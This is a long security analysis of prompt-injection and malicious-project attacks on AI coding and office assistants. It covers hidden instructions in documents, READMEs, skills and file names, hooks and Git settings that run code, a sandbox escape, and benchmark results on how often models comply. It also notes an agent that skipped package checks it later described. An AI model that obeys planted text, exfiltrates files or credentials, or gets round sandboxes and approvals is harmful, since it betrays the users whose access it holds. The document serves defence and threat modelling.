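Anthropic's current advice, in *Use Claude Cowork safely*, is more realistic. It tells users not to expect to check every command, and suggests they look for broader signs, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they asked. This might expose a clumsy attack, but it would have failed against PromptArmor's, because Claude opened a file in the folder that the user had asked it to analyse and then contacted Anthropic.

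The guide also recommends approving actions manually when a task involves sensitive files. Manual approval would have paused the upload, but the user would then have had to judge the same line of code.

Willison and PromptArmor are right on this part of the advice. The Decoder goes too far in arguing that ordinary people can learn to spot phishing but have no way to defend themselves against these attacks, because they can still decide what to connect and whose skills to use. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace was more careful, telling Apostol that technically skilled people are safer partly because they know how to isolate an agent and avoid risky connections, which Cowork's intended users mostly don't know how to do.

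Skilled users can miss malicious instructions too. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent out the user's cloud credentials, and the colleague ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. If staff at an AI company can miss such a step in text they could have read, office workers can't reasonably be expected to catch one in hidden text.

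Anthropic's engineers seem to accept much of this. In their account of the leak, they write that a non-technical worker "shouldn't be expected to judge" complicated commands, and that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. But in its safety guide, the company still tells Cowork users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions and says they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude".

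The warnings have some value, because a person who knows about the risk can decide not to hand over a tax return, even if they could never detect the attack itself. Willison credited Anthropic for its honesty, since no company can promise to block every future attack. But a warning protects users less than a fix would. Anthropic had known since October about the route this leak used, and only Anthropic could close it, so most of the responsibility for the leak lies with the company.

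### Keeping sensitive files away

The other half of Anthropic's advice, to keep sensitive files out of the connected folder, works better. It takes no technical knowledge and would have protected the loan estimate. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives staff and students the same advice.

But this rules out much of what people want from such an assistant. Anthropic's launch examples included making a list of expenses and tidying a downloads folder. A typical downloads folder holds bank statements and payslips next to files from strangers, and few people remember everything in it. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that users may not fully understand how much access they are granting. Anthropic now suggests a separate working folder for Claude, which solves the problem for tasks that don't involve private papers.

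Users can reduce the risk by keeping strangers' files out of the folder they connect. Anthropic explains that a successful injection requires Claude both to read something from an untrusted source and to be able to do something harmful. Someone who connects a folder containing only their own tax records, and uses no downloaded skills, mostly avoids the first condition, provided Claude isn't also reading email or websites. This works less well for contracts, because the other party often writes them.

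Both approaches assume that Claude can't access anything outside the connected folder. In summer 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that a Cowork session running on a Mac could reach files far outside it, and people who still run Cowork locally may remain exposed, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*.

### Microsoft's Copilot Cowork

In May 2026 PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a similar leak in Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a person's documents, email and messages in Microsoft 365. These files are in Microsoft's cloud storage, not on the user's computer. The user had again added a skill from the internet, and then asked for a review of the week's work. The agent sent the user a message, which it could do without approval, and opening the message gave the attacker access to the user's files.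 PromptArmor attributes this to the product's design and reports no fix, so the attack may still work.

The user had even less information than in Claude Cowork. The activity log showed that the agent had sent a message, but clicking on the entry did not reveal the harmful content. The user's best chance to notice anything was to read the skill before the task and perhaps spot five planted lines among 81.

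The attack succeeded in all five trials, in which the product chose between two Claude models. It also succeeded when the researchers selected the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

The gap is too large to be chance, even with only five trials. PromptArmor was reusing a text it already knew worked, whereas a benchmark averages over many attacks, including weak ones. The text was also planted in a skill, which the model was supposed to follow. A low benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a stranger's skill is safe to install.

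Skills can also include programs. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a skill that compared two documents as promised while its code gave an attacker control of the agent's sandbox. Clicking the stop button did not end the attack, because the code kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. Anthropic's guide sensibly advises users to stop a task if something feels wrong, but the Microsoft case shows that this protects them only if it also stops everything the assistant has started.

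### Other assistants that read a downloads folder

Microsoft also offers an agent for this kind of tidying. Its *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggests using Copilot Actions, the Windows agent mentioned earlier, for "organizing your Downloads folder". The agent features are off until an administrator of the computer enables them, according to SecurityWeek.

As with file names, there seems to be no published case of a downloaded document steering an assistant that was sorting a personal folder. The nearest equivalent is an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, which researchers demonstrated in January 2026, as Willison notes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a single untrusted message made the assistant send an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical. Superhuman has fixed the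 flaw.

An inbox, like a downloads folder, holds strangers' material beside private papers. In the Superhuman case, the hostile message only had to be among the things the assistant read. The user had not installed a skill or asked the assistant to follow anyone's directions. A hostile invoice in a folder that someone wanted sorted would also only have to be read.

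## The threat model the cases support

The published cases range from a file name in a code editor to a Word document in a folder of loan papers. Two real attacks are also relevant. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task from the project. In the other attack, three malicious npm packages planted Claude Code start-up hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

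### The cases compared

Where researchers played the attacker, the third column gives the person who could have written the material in a real attack.

| Case | Channel | Who could write it | What acted on it | What the user saw | At stake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | File name | Anyone able to add a file to the project | The model | No approval prompt | Details of the computer and the current file | Demonstration |
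| Copilot Chat | File name | Anyone able to add a file to the project | The model, then a script | Approval prompts for some actions | Whatever the user's account could reach | Demonstration |
| ReadSecBench | README | The project's author or a contributor | The model | A README in which 15 test readers missed the planted steps | Private files | Experiment |
| CIPR | Test and build files | A contributor, or someone with a stolen account | The project's own code, once the assistant ran it | A warning in 9.4% of test runs | A secret file | Experiment |
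| 0DIN | Setup notes and a step from outside | The project's author | The model, then a setup script | A few lines reporting a normal setup | Control of the computer | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control | Issues and pull requests | Anyone with a GitHub account | The model, in hosted agents | Usually nothing, as nobody was watching | Access keys and tokens | Demonstration |
| jqwik | Test output | The library's maintainer | The model | Nothing, in an interactive terminal | The user's own tests and code | Real release, no confirmed loss |
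| Rules File Backdoor | Instruction file | Whoever shared the file | The model | An ordinary list of rules | The program the user was building | Demonstration |
| Miasma | Settings files and one instruction file | Criminals with stolen access | The harness or editor, or the model in Cursor | A trust dialog, or nothing if they had trusted the project before | Passwords and access keys | Real attack |
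| Contagious Interview | Project settings | Fake recruiters | The editor | A trust dialog | The developer's computer | Real attack |
| GitSpawn | Git's settings in a copied folder | Whoever prepared the folder | Git, started by the harness | Nothing, or a trust dialog that came too late | Whatever the user's account could reach | Demonstration |
| Claude Cowork | Downloaded Word document | Whoever shared the document | The model | One line for the running command | A loan estimate | Demonstration |

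In most of these cases the attacker never directly accessed the victim's computer. The user opened something, and software that already had the user's access carried out the attack, either after an ordinary request or before the user had made one.

Most of the researchers' demonstrations in the table depend on a model following text, whereas in the real attacks known to have run code, a program read a settings file and did what the file specified. The known hostile text, mainly the jqwik instruction and the 43 hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, has no confirmed victims.

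Criminals may prefer methods that worked before AI assistants existed. But the difference could also come from what investigators can see. A malicious settings file stays in a project's public history, whereas a model that followed a sentence in a README may leave only a log on the victim's computer. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore only weak evidence that persuasive text is harmless in practice.

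Counts of "incidents" are not conclusive evidence of real attacks either, because some include demonstrations. The OECD's public database entry *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* classes the 0DIN test as an incident with "direct harm to developers", although the researchers attacked nobody.

### Assets, attackers, entry points and boundaries

A threat model describes what someone needs to protect, what an attacker can do, where the attacker's material can get in, and where a check could stop it. People use it mainly to decide what to defend against and what to leave alone.

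The assets at risk include more than the files in the open folder. Passwords and access keys matter most, then private documents, because passwords and keys give access to other systems. The user's own work is also at risk, since a planted rule can make an assistant write faulty code. An attack can also spread to other people's computers. Miasma used stolen credentials to infect more projects, so a developer who publishes software is also protecting the people who use it.

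An attacker needs little to carry out these attacks. Zhu and colleagues assume someone who can change any file in a project but does not know how the user will word a request or what is on the user's computer. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who edits only a project's documentation and setup files so that an assistant installs the wrong package, or the right one from the wrong place. The project contains no malicious code, and the attacker exploits no software flaw. The attacker only has to publish a package beforehand or run a server that supplies one.

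Bagmar and Saraf describe the result as a chain of delegation. The developer relies on the assistant, the assistant relies on the project's files, and the files name a package that some server supplies. Nobody along the way checks the package against what the developer wanted. An installation is safe only if the package comes from a trusted source, is the one the developer meant, and has no known unpatched flaw in the requested version.

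Some material in a project takes effect when the user opens the folder, some when the user trusts it, some when the model reads a file, and some only when the assistant runs the project's code. Updates bring in new material long after the user has formed an opinion of the project.

A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted source reaches something with more power. Workspace trust guards the point where a folder's settings reach the editor or harness. Approval prompts guard the point where the model's request becomes an action, and a sandbox limits what the resulting process can reach. Nothing comparable guards the point where a stranger's text joins the user's request in the model's context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that current language models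 enforce no security boundary at that point.

### What to assume about the folder

The sender controls every name, file, history entry and hidden folder. GitSpawn is the clearest case, because the harmful setting was in a folder that most people never open and that a review of the public project would not have covered. Miasma's commits had false dates and, in one project, the name of GitHub's automation service. A recipient who treats any part of the folder as neutral information, such as the date of the last change, is trusting the sender.

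This is also why a manual check can't prove that a folder is safe. Datadog Security Labs points out that a reviewer has to find every possible hiding place, because an attacker needs only one. Its researchers had noticed that developers were learning to look for hostile hooks and skills, so they looked for other ways to run code in a trusted project. They found one in Codex and another in Claude Code, and both may still work. In 0DIN's demonstration, even a complete review of the folder would have missed the harmful step, because that step was not in the folder.

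A project with a good reputation can become unsafe. This happened to Microsoft's durabletask when criminals used stolen access, and to jqwik when its real maintainer decided to protest. Better account security might have prevented the durabletask attack but not the jqwik protest, and checking who owned the projects would not have warned users of either. Popularity is even weaker evidence of safety, because attackers can buy it. Zhu and colleagues cite research on campaigns that gave malicious GitHub projects fake stars.

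Trust in a project should therefore lapse when the project is updated. A developer who inspected version 1.9 of a library has not checked what later versions changed. In practice nobody inspects every update, so it is realistic to assume that some of the code on a working computer has never been read by anyone who uses that computer.

### What to assume about the model and the user

The model will sometimes do what the attacker wants. How often depends heavily on the setting. Four of the five models that Nakibly and Babo tested followed none of the 43 attacks, while Codex ran the planted code in nearly half of Zhu and colleagues' test runs. A developer can't predict the rate just from knowing which model is in use. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of model and harness on poisoned setup instructions. In one scenario, a model caught the attack in all ten runs, but in only 9 of 30 when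 the researchers changed only the harness. In a close variant, the difference went the other way, from none of ten runs to all ten.

A model that knows about an attack may still not look for it. In one session, an agent installed a package with a misleading name. When someone later asked whether it had verified the package, the agent described in full the checks it had skipped. So a sensible answer to "is this safe?" is poor evidence that the assistant considered the question before it acted.

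The cases support assuming that the user will not notice a planted instruction. In Kao and colleagues' study, none of the 15 readers identified a planted step, and the visible document in the Cowork demonstration contained nothing to identify. There are exceptions, such as the Java developer who spotted the jqwik instruction in a log. But that was two days after the release, and one person's discovery can protect only the people who hear about it in time.

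Users often click "trust" without inspecting a project, partly because the dialogs give them little to inspect. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared the dialogs of four command-line assistants in May 2026, all of which could start a project's MCP servers once the user agreed. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor warned about them without listing them, and Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI didn't mention them. All four dialogs had "yes" already selected, so the user only had to press Enter.

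According to Adversa AI, Claude Code versions before 2.1 warned that a project's MCP servers could run code, and let the user trust the folder without them. The later dialog said that Claude Code would be able to work with files "here". But an MCP server runs with all the user's rights and can read files anywhere, so even someone who read the whole dialog would have underestimated what they were allowing.

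An attacker's code may run before the model does. One of the flaws Manifold reported, since fixed, was in the open-source assistant goose. According to the advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, the attack needed "no submitted prompt, no model call, no tool approval, no trust prompt". A developer who plans to watch the assistant closely would therefore be too late to prevent the attack, as would one who opens a folder with the assistant to check whether the folder is safe.

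### What to assume about the damage

A local assistant normally has the user's own permissions, and so does any program it starts. OpenAI said that one of the Codex flaws could let an attacker's code "read, change, or delete the user's files" and reach other resources open to the account. The user can tell little about what the assistant can reach from the name of the open folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks before its file tools read anything outside the folder where it started, but in auto mode it reads such files without asking.

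These rights matter most in combination. The Comment and Control attack worked on hosted agents, but according to a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the pattern probably extends to any agent that takes in untrusted GitHub content and can run tools in an environment that holds valuable credentials. A developer's laptop often fits that description. It fits less well if the assistant runs under an account with no credentials worth stealing, and this is one of the few conditions in the threat model that a user can change.

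An attack that succeeds once can continue after the session ends. The npm packages that Datadog Security Labs describes ran again each time someone reopened the project. Miasma added hooks to the user's settings, outside the project. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, planted rules often remained in the assistant's files even when the model had refused to follow them. Deleting the suspicious folder may therefore not end the attack. A week without visible problems doesn't show that nothing happened either, because stolen keys keep working until somebody replaces them.

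These assumptions are pessimistic and meant for folders from strangers. Applying all of them to every folder would make an assistant nearly useless. A developer working alone on their own code, with few outside packages, can reasonably relax most of them, though the jqwik case shows that a stranger's text can still reach such a project.

### How official guidance compares

Government bodies agree most clearly that models will sometimes comply with injected instructions. David C argues in the NCSC post that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, as Unit 42 did, is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix exists, when there may never be one. The post proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that outsiders can trick into using its authority on their behalf.

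An attacker who steers the assistant could do as much damage as one with direct access to its tools. David C suggests that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The post also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but strict for a local assistant, because a stranger who writes a README has no rights on the user's laptop. An assistant that had read the README could summarise the project but not install it, which is often what the user wanted. The rule makes more sense as advice about where to do the work, because the user can safely give the stranger more rights on a machine where the user has nothing to lose.

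Some of the NCSC advice suits companies better than individuals. David C recommends logging an AI system's actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning. But an attacker targeting a local assistant can install the same product and test attacks on their own computer, so the victim's logs may contain only the attempt that worked.

In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to a passage quoted by TinyFish, an AI company, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the guidance also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. That is good advice, but people often do the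 opposite on their own computers. Getting an unknown project to run is one of the riskier tasks, yet it is a natural first thing to try with a new assistant.

In early 2025, the US standards institute NIST gave a narrower warning that many agents were vulnerable to "agent hijacking", which it defined as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. Models have improved a great deal since, so the definition is now more useful than the claim about how many agents were vulnerable.

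Neither this definition nor the NCSC post, which is about prompt injection, covers attacks such as GitSpawn and Miasma's hooks, in which a program rather than the model acted on a settings file. A developer who relied only on guidance about prompt injection could choose the most resistant model available and still have passwords stolen by a hook.

The security non-profit OWASP (2025) covers more of the cases in its list of ten risks for AI agents, to which more than 100 experts contributed. The categories summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* match the cases fairly well. "Agent goal hijack" describes the cases involving file names and READMEs, and "identity and privilege abuse" describes an agent that leaks credentials inherited from its user. Other categories cover compromised tools and plugins, unexpected code execution, and memory. But the list doesn't identify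 which risks apply before the first prompt, which matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to open a folder.

### What vendors leave out

Vendors also have threat models, which show in their reasons for rejecting reports. Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report because it considers accepting the trust dialog to be consent to the project's entire configuration. On this view, a program crosses a security boundary only if it runs before the user answers the dialog, and Anthropic fixes flaws that allow this. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, but Adversa AI's report described a way for a project to avoid such a prompt, and that method may still work.

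Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the line there and objects only that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are consenting to. That objection seems fair, because consent to "the full configuration" is meaningful only when a person has seen the configuration or at least knows that it can start programs. Codex comes closer to this standard because it requires a second decision about a project's hooks after the user has trusted the folder, though the user can still approve a hook without reading the script it starts.

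Cursor closed Manifold's July report about Cursor's command-line agent as informative, according to Infosecurity Magazine, because the attack required the user to clone or open an attacker's project and because Manifold had not shown a way around workspace trust. The first reason would exclude most of the cases in the table. Manifold replied that the product is meant for cloning projects, and that an earlier Cursor flaw with a severity of 8.8 had the same requirement. The second reason is better in principle, since a vendor has to define its security boundary somewhere, but it fits this case poorly because, until Cursor fixed the problem, the command ran before the user was asked whether to trust the workspace.

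Google's exclusion was different because it covered problems the company already knew about. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as "known issues" in Antigravity, its AI code editor. Researchers who reported them could not earn a reward. Refusing to pay for such reports is reasonable, but users are still exposed until the problems are fixed.

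Known flaws can also pass from one product to another. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Google based Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf. Johann Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and he found that Google had not corrected them before launching Antigravity.

The vendors' main argument has some merit, because no vendor can promise that a stranger's commands are harmless. If every harmful project counted as a flaw in the editor, the vendor would be responsible for any harmful code on GitHub.

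Vendors leave the remaining risk to users, who are badly placed to manage it. According to Anthropic's security page, users are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them, but in auto mode they may have nothing to approve. It also notes that no system is completely immune to attack and recommends virtual machines for running scripts. Developers would do well to rely more on virtual machines than on their own ability to catch a bad command. They should also read each vendor's exclusions as a list of the risks left to them.

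### A worked estimate

Nobody has measured how often people open poisoned projects, so any estimate of how often a team would encounter one has to use assumed numbers. If 1,000 users each open 20 strangers' projects a year, and one opening in 10,000 involves a poisoned project, that makes 20,000 openings and two encounters a year.

The example assumes that an encounter succeeds 45.5% of the time, the rate Zhu and colleagues measured when Codex ran a project's tests without approvals. At that rate, two encounters a year produce about 0.9 compromises. If one opening in 1,000 is poisoned, there are 20 encounters and about nine compromises a year. The table also includes the 8.6% rate for fixing a bug, to show how much the task matters.

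| Assumed share of openings that are poisoned | Encounters a year | Compromises if every user runs the tests | Compromises if every user fixes a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 9.1 | 1.7 |

Under the lower assumption, one user's risk is about 1 in 1,100 a year, which many people would readily accept. Their employer might not, because if compromises were independent, the company would have about a 60% chance of at least one in a year, and one stolen key can be enough for an attacker to reach everyone else.

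Almost all the uncertainty is in the first column, the share of poisoned projects, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The success rate matters much less, since across Zhu and colleagues' 95% confidence interval of 41.1% to 50.0%, the first result varies only from 0.8 to 1.0. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in about one popular README in 500,000, which would give this company one encounter every 25 years. But they didn't count visible instructions, poisoned tests or hostile settings, so their figure is too low for this purpose by an unknown amount.

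The relevant measure is also the share of project openings that involve a malicious project, rather than the share of all projects that are malicious. Attackers promote their projects, so a small number of malicious ones can account for a larger share of openings than of projects, as the downloads in the FakeGit campaign suggest.

The estimate treats encounters as independent, but they often aren't. Colleagues share projects, so a year with no compromises may be followed by one in which a whole team opens the same infected folder, and an average of 0.9 doesn't show this variation. The estimate also leaves out documents, emails, copied archives, and updates to projects that users already trust. Such updates are how durabletask and jqwik reached people.

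The success rate comes from one assistant, one type of theft and sessions where nobody was there to approve the assistant's actions. Other assistants did better in the same benchmark, and approval prompts would presumably stop some attacks. But a flaw like GitSpawn doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the rate could be close to 100% on a vulnerable version. The calculation also counts every compromise equally, whether the attacker gets a test password or the key to a company's software releases.

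The share of GitHub projects that are poisoned is irrelevant to the risk for someone an attacker has chosen. When a fake recruiter sends a developer a "take-home exercise", the chance that the folder is poisoned is 100%, so the risk depends only on whether the attack works. If it fails, the attacker can send another. People who maintain popular software, hold keys to a company's systems or are looking for work in public have the most reason to assume that a folder they receive is poisoned.

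## Which protections hold up

People who have good reason to suspect that a folder contains an attack often have to open it anyway, because it holds a recruiter's coding exercise or a client's website. Several protections can still prevent a loss, and some of them work even if neither the model nor the user detects the attack.

### Before anything in the folder takes effect

A tool can treat a stranger's folder as a set of plain files. It then ignores the project's hooks, tasks and MCP servers, and when its harness runs Git in the background, it disables any program listed in the folder's Git settings. This works even if nobody recognises the attack, because a hook that the harness never reads can't run. This protection would have stopped GitSpawn, as well as the hooks and tasks in Miasma and Contagious Interview.

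VS Code and Codex ignore many of these settings until the user grants trust, but Gemini CLI's trust dialog is off by default. Keeping Git calls safe has been harder. Claude Code's original flaw, for example, came back. A vendor could guard against this with an automatic test that opens a prepared folder before each release and fails if any program runs.

This barely inconveniences someone who only wants to look at a project. But contributors lose the project's build tasks and helper programs, so most will eventually grant trust. The protection then ends, unless the tool prompts them again when the settings change. It also doesn't protect against hostile text, or against harmful code that the assistant runs because the user asked it to run the tests.

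### Removing, labelling and showing text

A harness can also control what text reaches the model. The best evidence on the drawbacks comes from Isbarov and colleagues, who tested several protections on hosted agents that review pull requests. They ran nine attacks and five harmless review tasks, five times each.

| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
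| None | 9 | 5 |
| No access token left in the project folder | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed | 3 | 4 |
| Reviews only for approved authors | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

Filtering by author looks best because all nine attacks came from outsiders, whom the filter was bound to stop. It would not have stopped jqwik, where the author was the real maintainer, or durabletask, where the attackers had stolen access. It also makes little sense for a freshly cloned project, where every author is a stranger. It is more useful to developers working on their own projects, who could have the assistant read only their colleagues' issues, though they would then have to read bug reports from the public themselves.

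Removing Markdown files, which include most READMEs and instruction files, stopped six of the nine attacks, but on a laptop it would also remove the setup guide that the user wanted the assistant to follow. The number of runs was also small, and an attack that failed five times out of five could still work up to 43% of the time.

Preventing the agent from merging code did not stop any of the attacks from misleading it. Four of the nine were meant to distort the agent's judgement, for example by getting it to overlook a security fault, and restricting its actions can't prevent that. Similarly, when someone asks a local assistant whether a project is safe, a hostile file may influence the answer even if the assistant can't take harmful actions itself.

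The harness can label outside text instead of removing it. One such method, called spotlighting, marks the text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. This keeps the README available and adds little overhead. But Isbarov and colleagues note that such methods work inside the model's context, so they still depend on the model to act on the label. Protections enforced by the surrounding software are harder to bypass with planted text.

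Removing text that a person can't see takes little effort and has few drawbacks. It stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay, and would also have stopped Pillar's invisible rules and the hidden instructions in the Cowork document. Attackers can respond by making their instructions visible, which may not reduce their chances much, since Kao and colleagues' readers missed visible instructions too.

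That result also limits how much users can gain from seeing everything the model receives. A typical session starts with thousands of words of preloaded text, which few people would read. Showing only the differences would be more useful, such as text that the model received but the page did not display, or an instruction file that changed since the last session.

### How well current models resist

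A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, with results for coding and for computer use, where the model operates a computer through its screen. Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest version, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

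Fable 5.1 did very well in one set of tests by the security company Gray Swan, which ran 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions and chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

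The comparison between companies is approximate. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's misuse filters on, and tested the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also chose to publish its rivals' scores, though an outside company produced them.

The results were much worse against an attacker that learns. Gray Swan's program Shade improves its attacks by trial and error. Its newest version trained on 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts at each of them. The computer-use test allowed 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The table gives results with and without "probes", which check what a tool returns and flag apparent instructions before the model acts. All four models used extended reasoning.

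| Model | Coding attempts that succeeded, no probes | Coding attempts that succeeded, with probes | Coding scenarios breached at least once, with probes | Computer-use attempts that succeeded, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 | 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 | 1.46% |

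The probes greatly reduced the share of attempts that succeeded, but barely reduced the number of scenarios that the attacker could eventually breach, because a patient attacker needs only one text that works.

In Fable 5.1's coding test, every successful attack was against an older model, Opus 4.8, which receives requests that Anthropic's filters flag as possible cyberattacks. The filters rerouted about 64% of the test's requests this way. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the attacks. That doesn't prove it is immune, because the filters may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Because of this rerouting, a user who chooses a resistant model may not have its protection during an attack. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

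Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. That is fair for a hosted service, but an attacker can practise on a local assistant unobserved. They still wouldn't know the victim's files or request, so the real risk from a carefully prepared attack probably lies between the two sets of results.

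Even a very low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety, because attackers can repeat their attempts and reach many people. As Willison writes, "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". If a planted text works 1% of the time and 500 people open the folder, the attacker can expect five victims and, if the outcomes are independent, has a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Repeating an attack on one target helps the attacker less than this calculation suggests. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight. Evidently, attacks on some targets fail no matter how often they are repeated, while attacks on others succeed within a few attempts.

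In February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts against the same model succeeded in coding tests. Seven months later, Gray Swan's new attacker breached the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. An attack success rate of zero is therefore little evidence of how a model will handle attacks that nobody has tried yet. Because the tests were different, the results don't show that the models got worse.

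A resistant model is still worth having because it would probably have stopped many of the README and file name attacks with no extra effort from the user. But it can't stop a hook, or a poisoned test file that it runs without noticing anything wrong. Written security rules don't make up for this. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, they led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce thefts.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

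If the model follows a planted instruction, an approval prompt gives the user a chance to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of approval prompts. This alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each coding session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Hyrax, a company that wrote about the results, reports that 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

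Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, so the true rate could be higher. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because one would expect it of anyone who has just approved 50 harmless commands, and a local assistant can easily produce that many in an afternoon.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. People may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would spot an attack in one. But a few important decisions are more likely to get a person's attention than many small ones. For example, an assistant could ask once whether it may use the network for a task, and then follow the answer.

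In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode has been the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans since August 2026. Hyrax reports that companies on the Enterprise plan, and those that use Claude through cloud platforms, still have to switch it on.

Auto mode also did well in Anthropic's tests of web browsing in Cowork. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at least once in 10 of 110 scenarios. With auto mode, they succeeded in none. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode, so this result is less impressive than it would be against an attacker like Shade.

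An outside test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version of auto mode missed most of the risky actions in a set of deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that auto mode may slightly increase delay and expense, and that its classifier may sometimes block harmless actions. It also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate the risk, and still recommends an isolated environment.

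The evidence suggests that the classifier works better than a tired user, at least for recognisably dangerous commands. Neither is likely to help much against the poisoned test suites, or against a program that the harness or Git starts automatically.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox can limit the damage after all other protections have failed. In Kao and colleagues' experiment, only blocking network access stopped OpenDevin from sending out the private file.

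How much a sandbox protects depends partly on what it covers. VS Code's sandbox leaves out the built-in file tools, and GitSpawn's program ran outside the assistant's sandbox. A virtual machine that contains the whole editor, including its harness and Git, would cover all of these. Both sandboxes and filters have had published failures, so relying on any one of them is risky.

A sandbox's protection also depends on its network rules. One that allows all outgoing traffic, as VS Code's does by default, may protect the files outside it, but an attacker can still receive everything inside it.

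Blocking the network completely is impractical for many tasks, because installing a project usually requires downloads and some tests need to contact a server. The usual compromise is a list of permitted sites, which takes effort to maintain. Stolen data can still leave through any permitted site that accepts uploads, as it did in the Cowork leak.

The simplest way to protect a password or access key is to keep it away from the assistant. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that don't run a live service and that have strict spending limits. A thief could then do little with them. For the hosted agents that Isbarov and colleagues tested, keeping the access token out of the project folder was the only measure that stopped some attacks without disrupting any of the harmless tasks.

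Keeping keys out of the assistant's reach is harder on a personal laptop, where they accumulate over years in settings files and browsers. A separate user account helps if it can't read the main account's files. A separate virtual machine or an old computer is better. Setup takes an hour or so, and moving work across is somewhat inconvenient, but that seems worthwhile for a developer who opens strangers' projects every week. None of these options protects private documents that the user wants the assistant to read.

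### Limiting which powers an assistant combines

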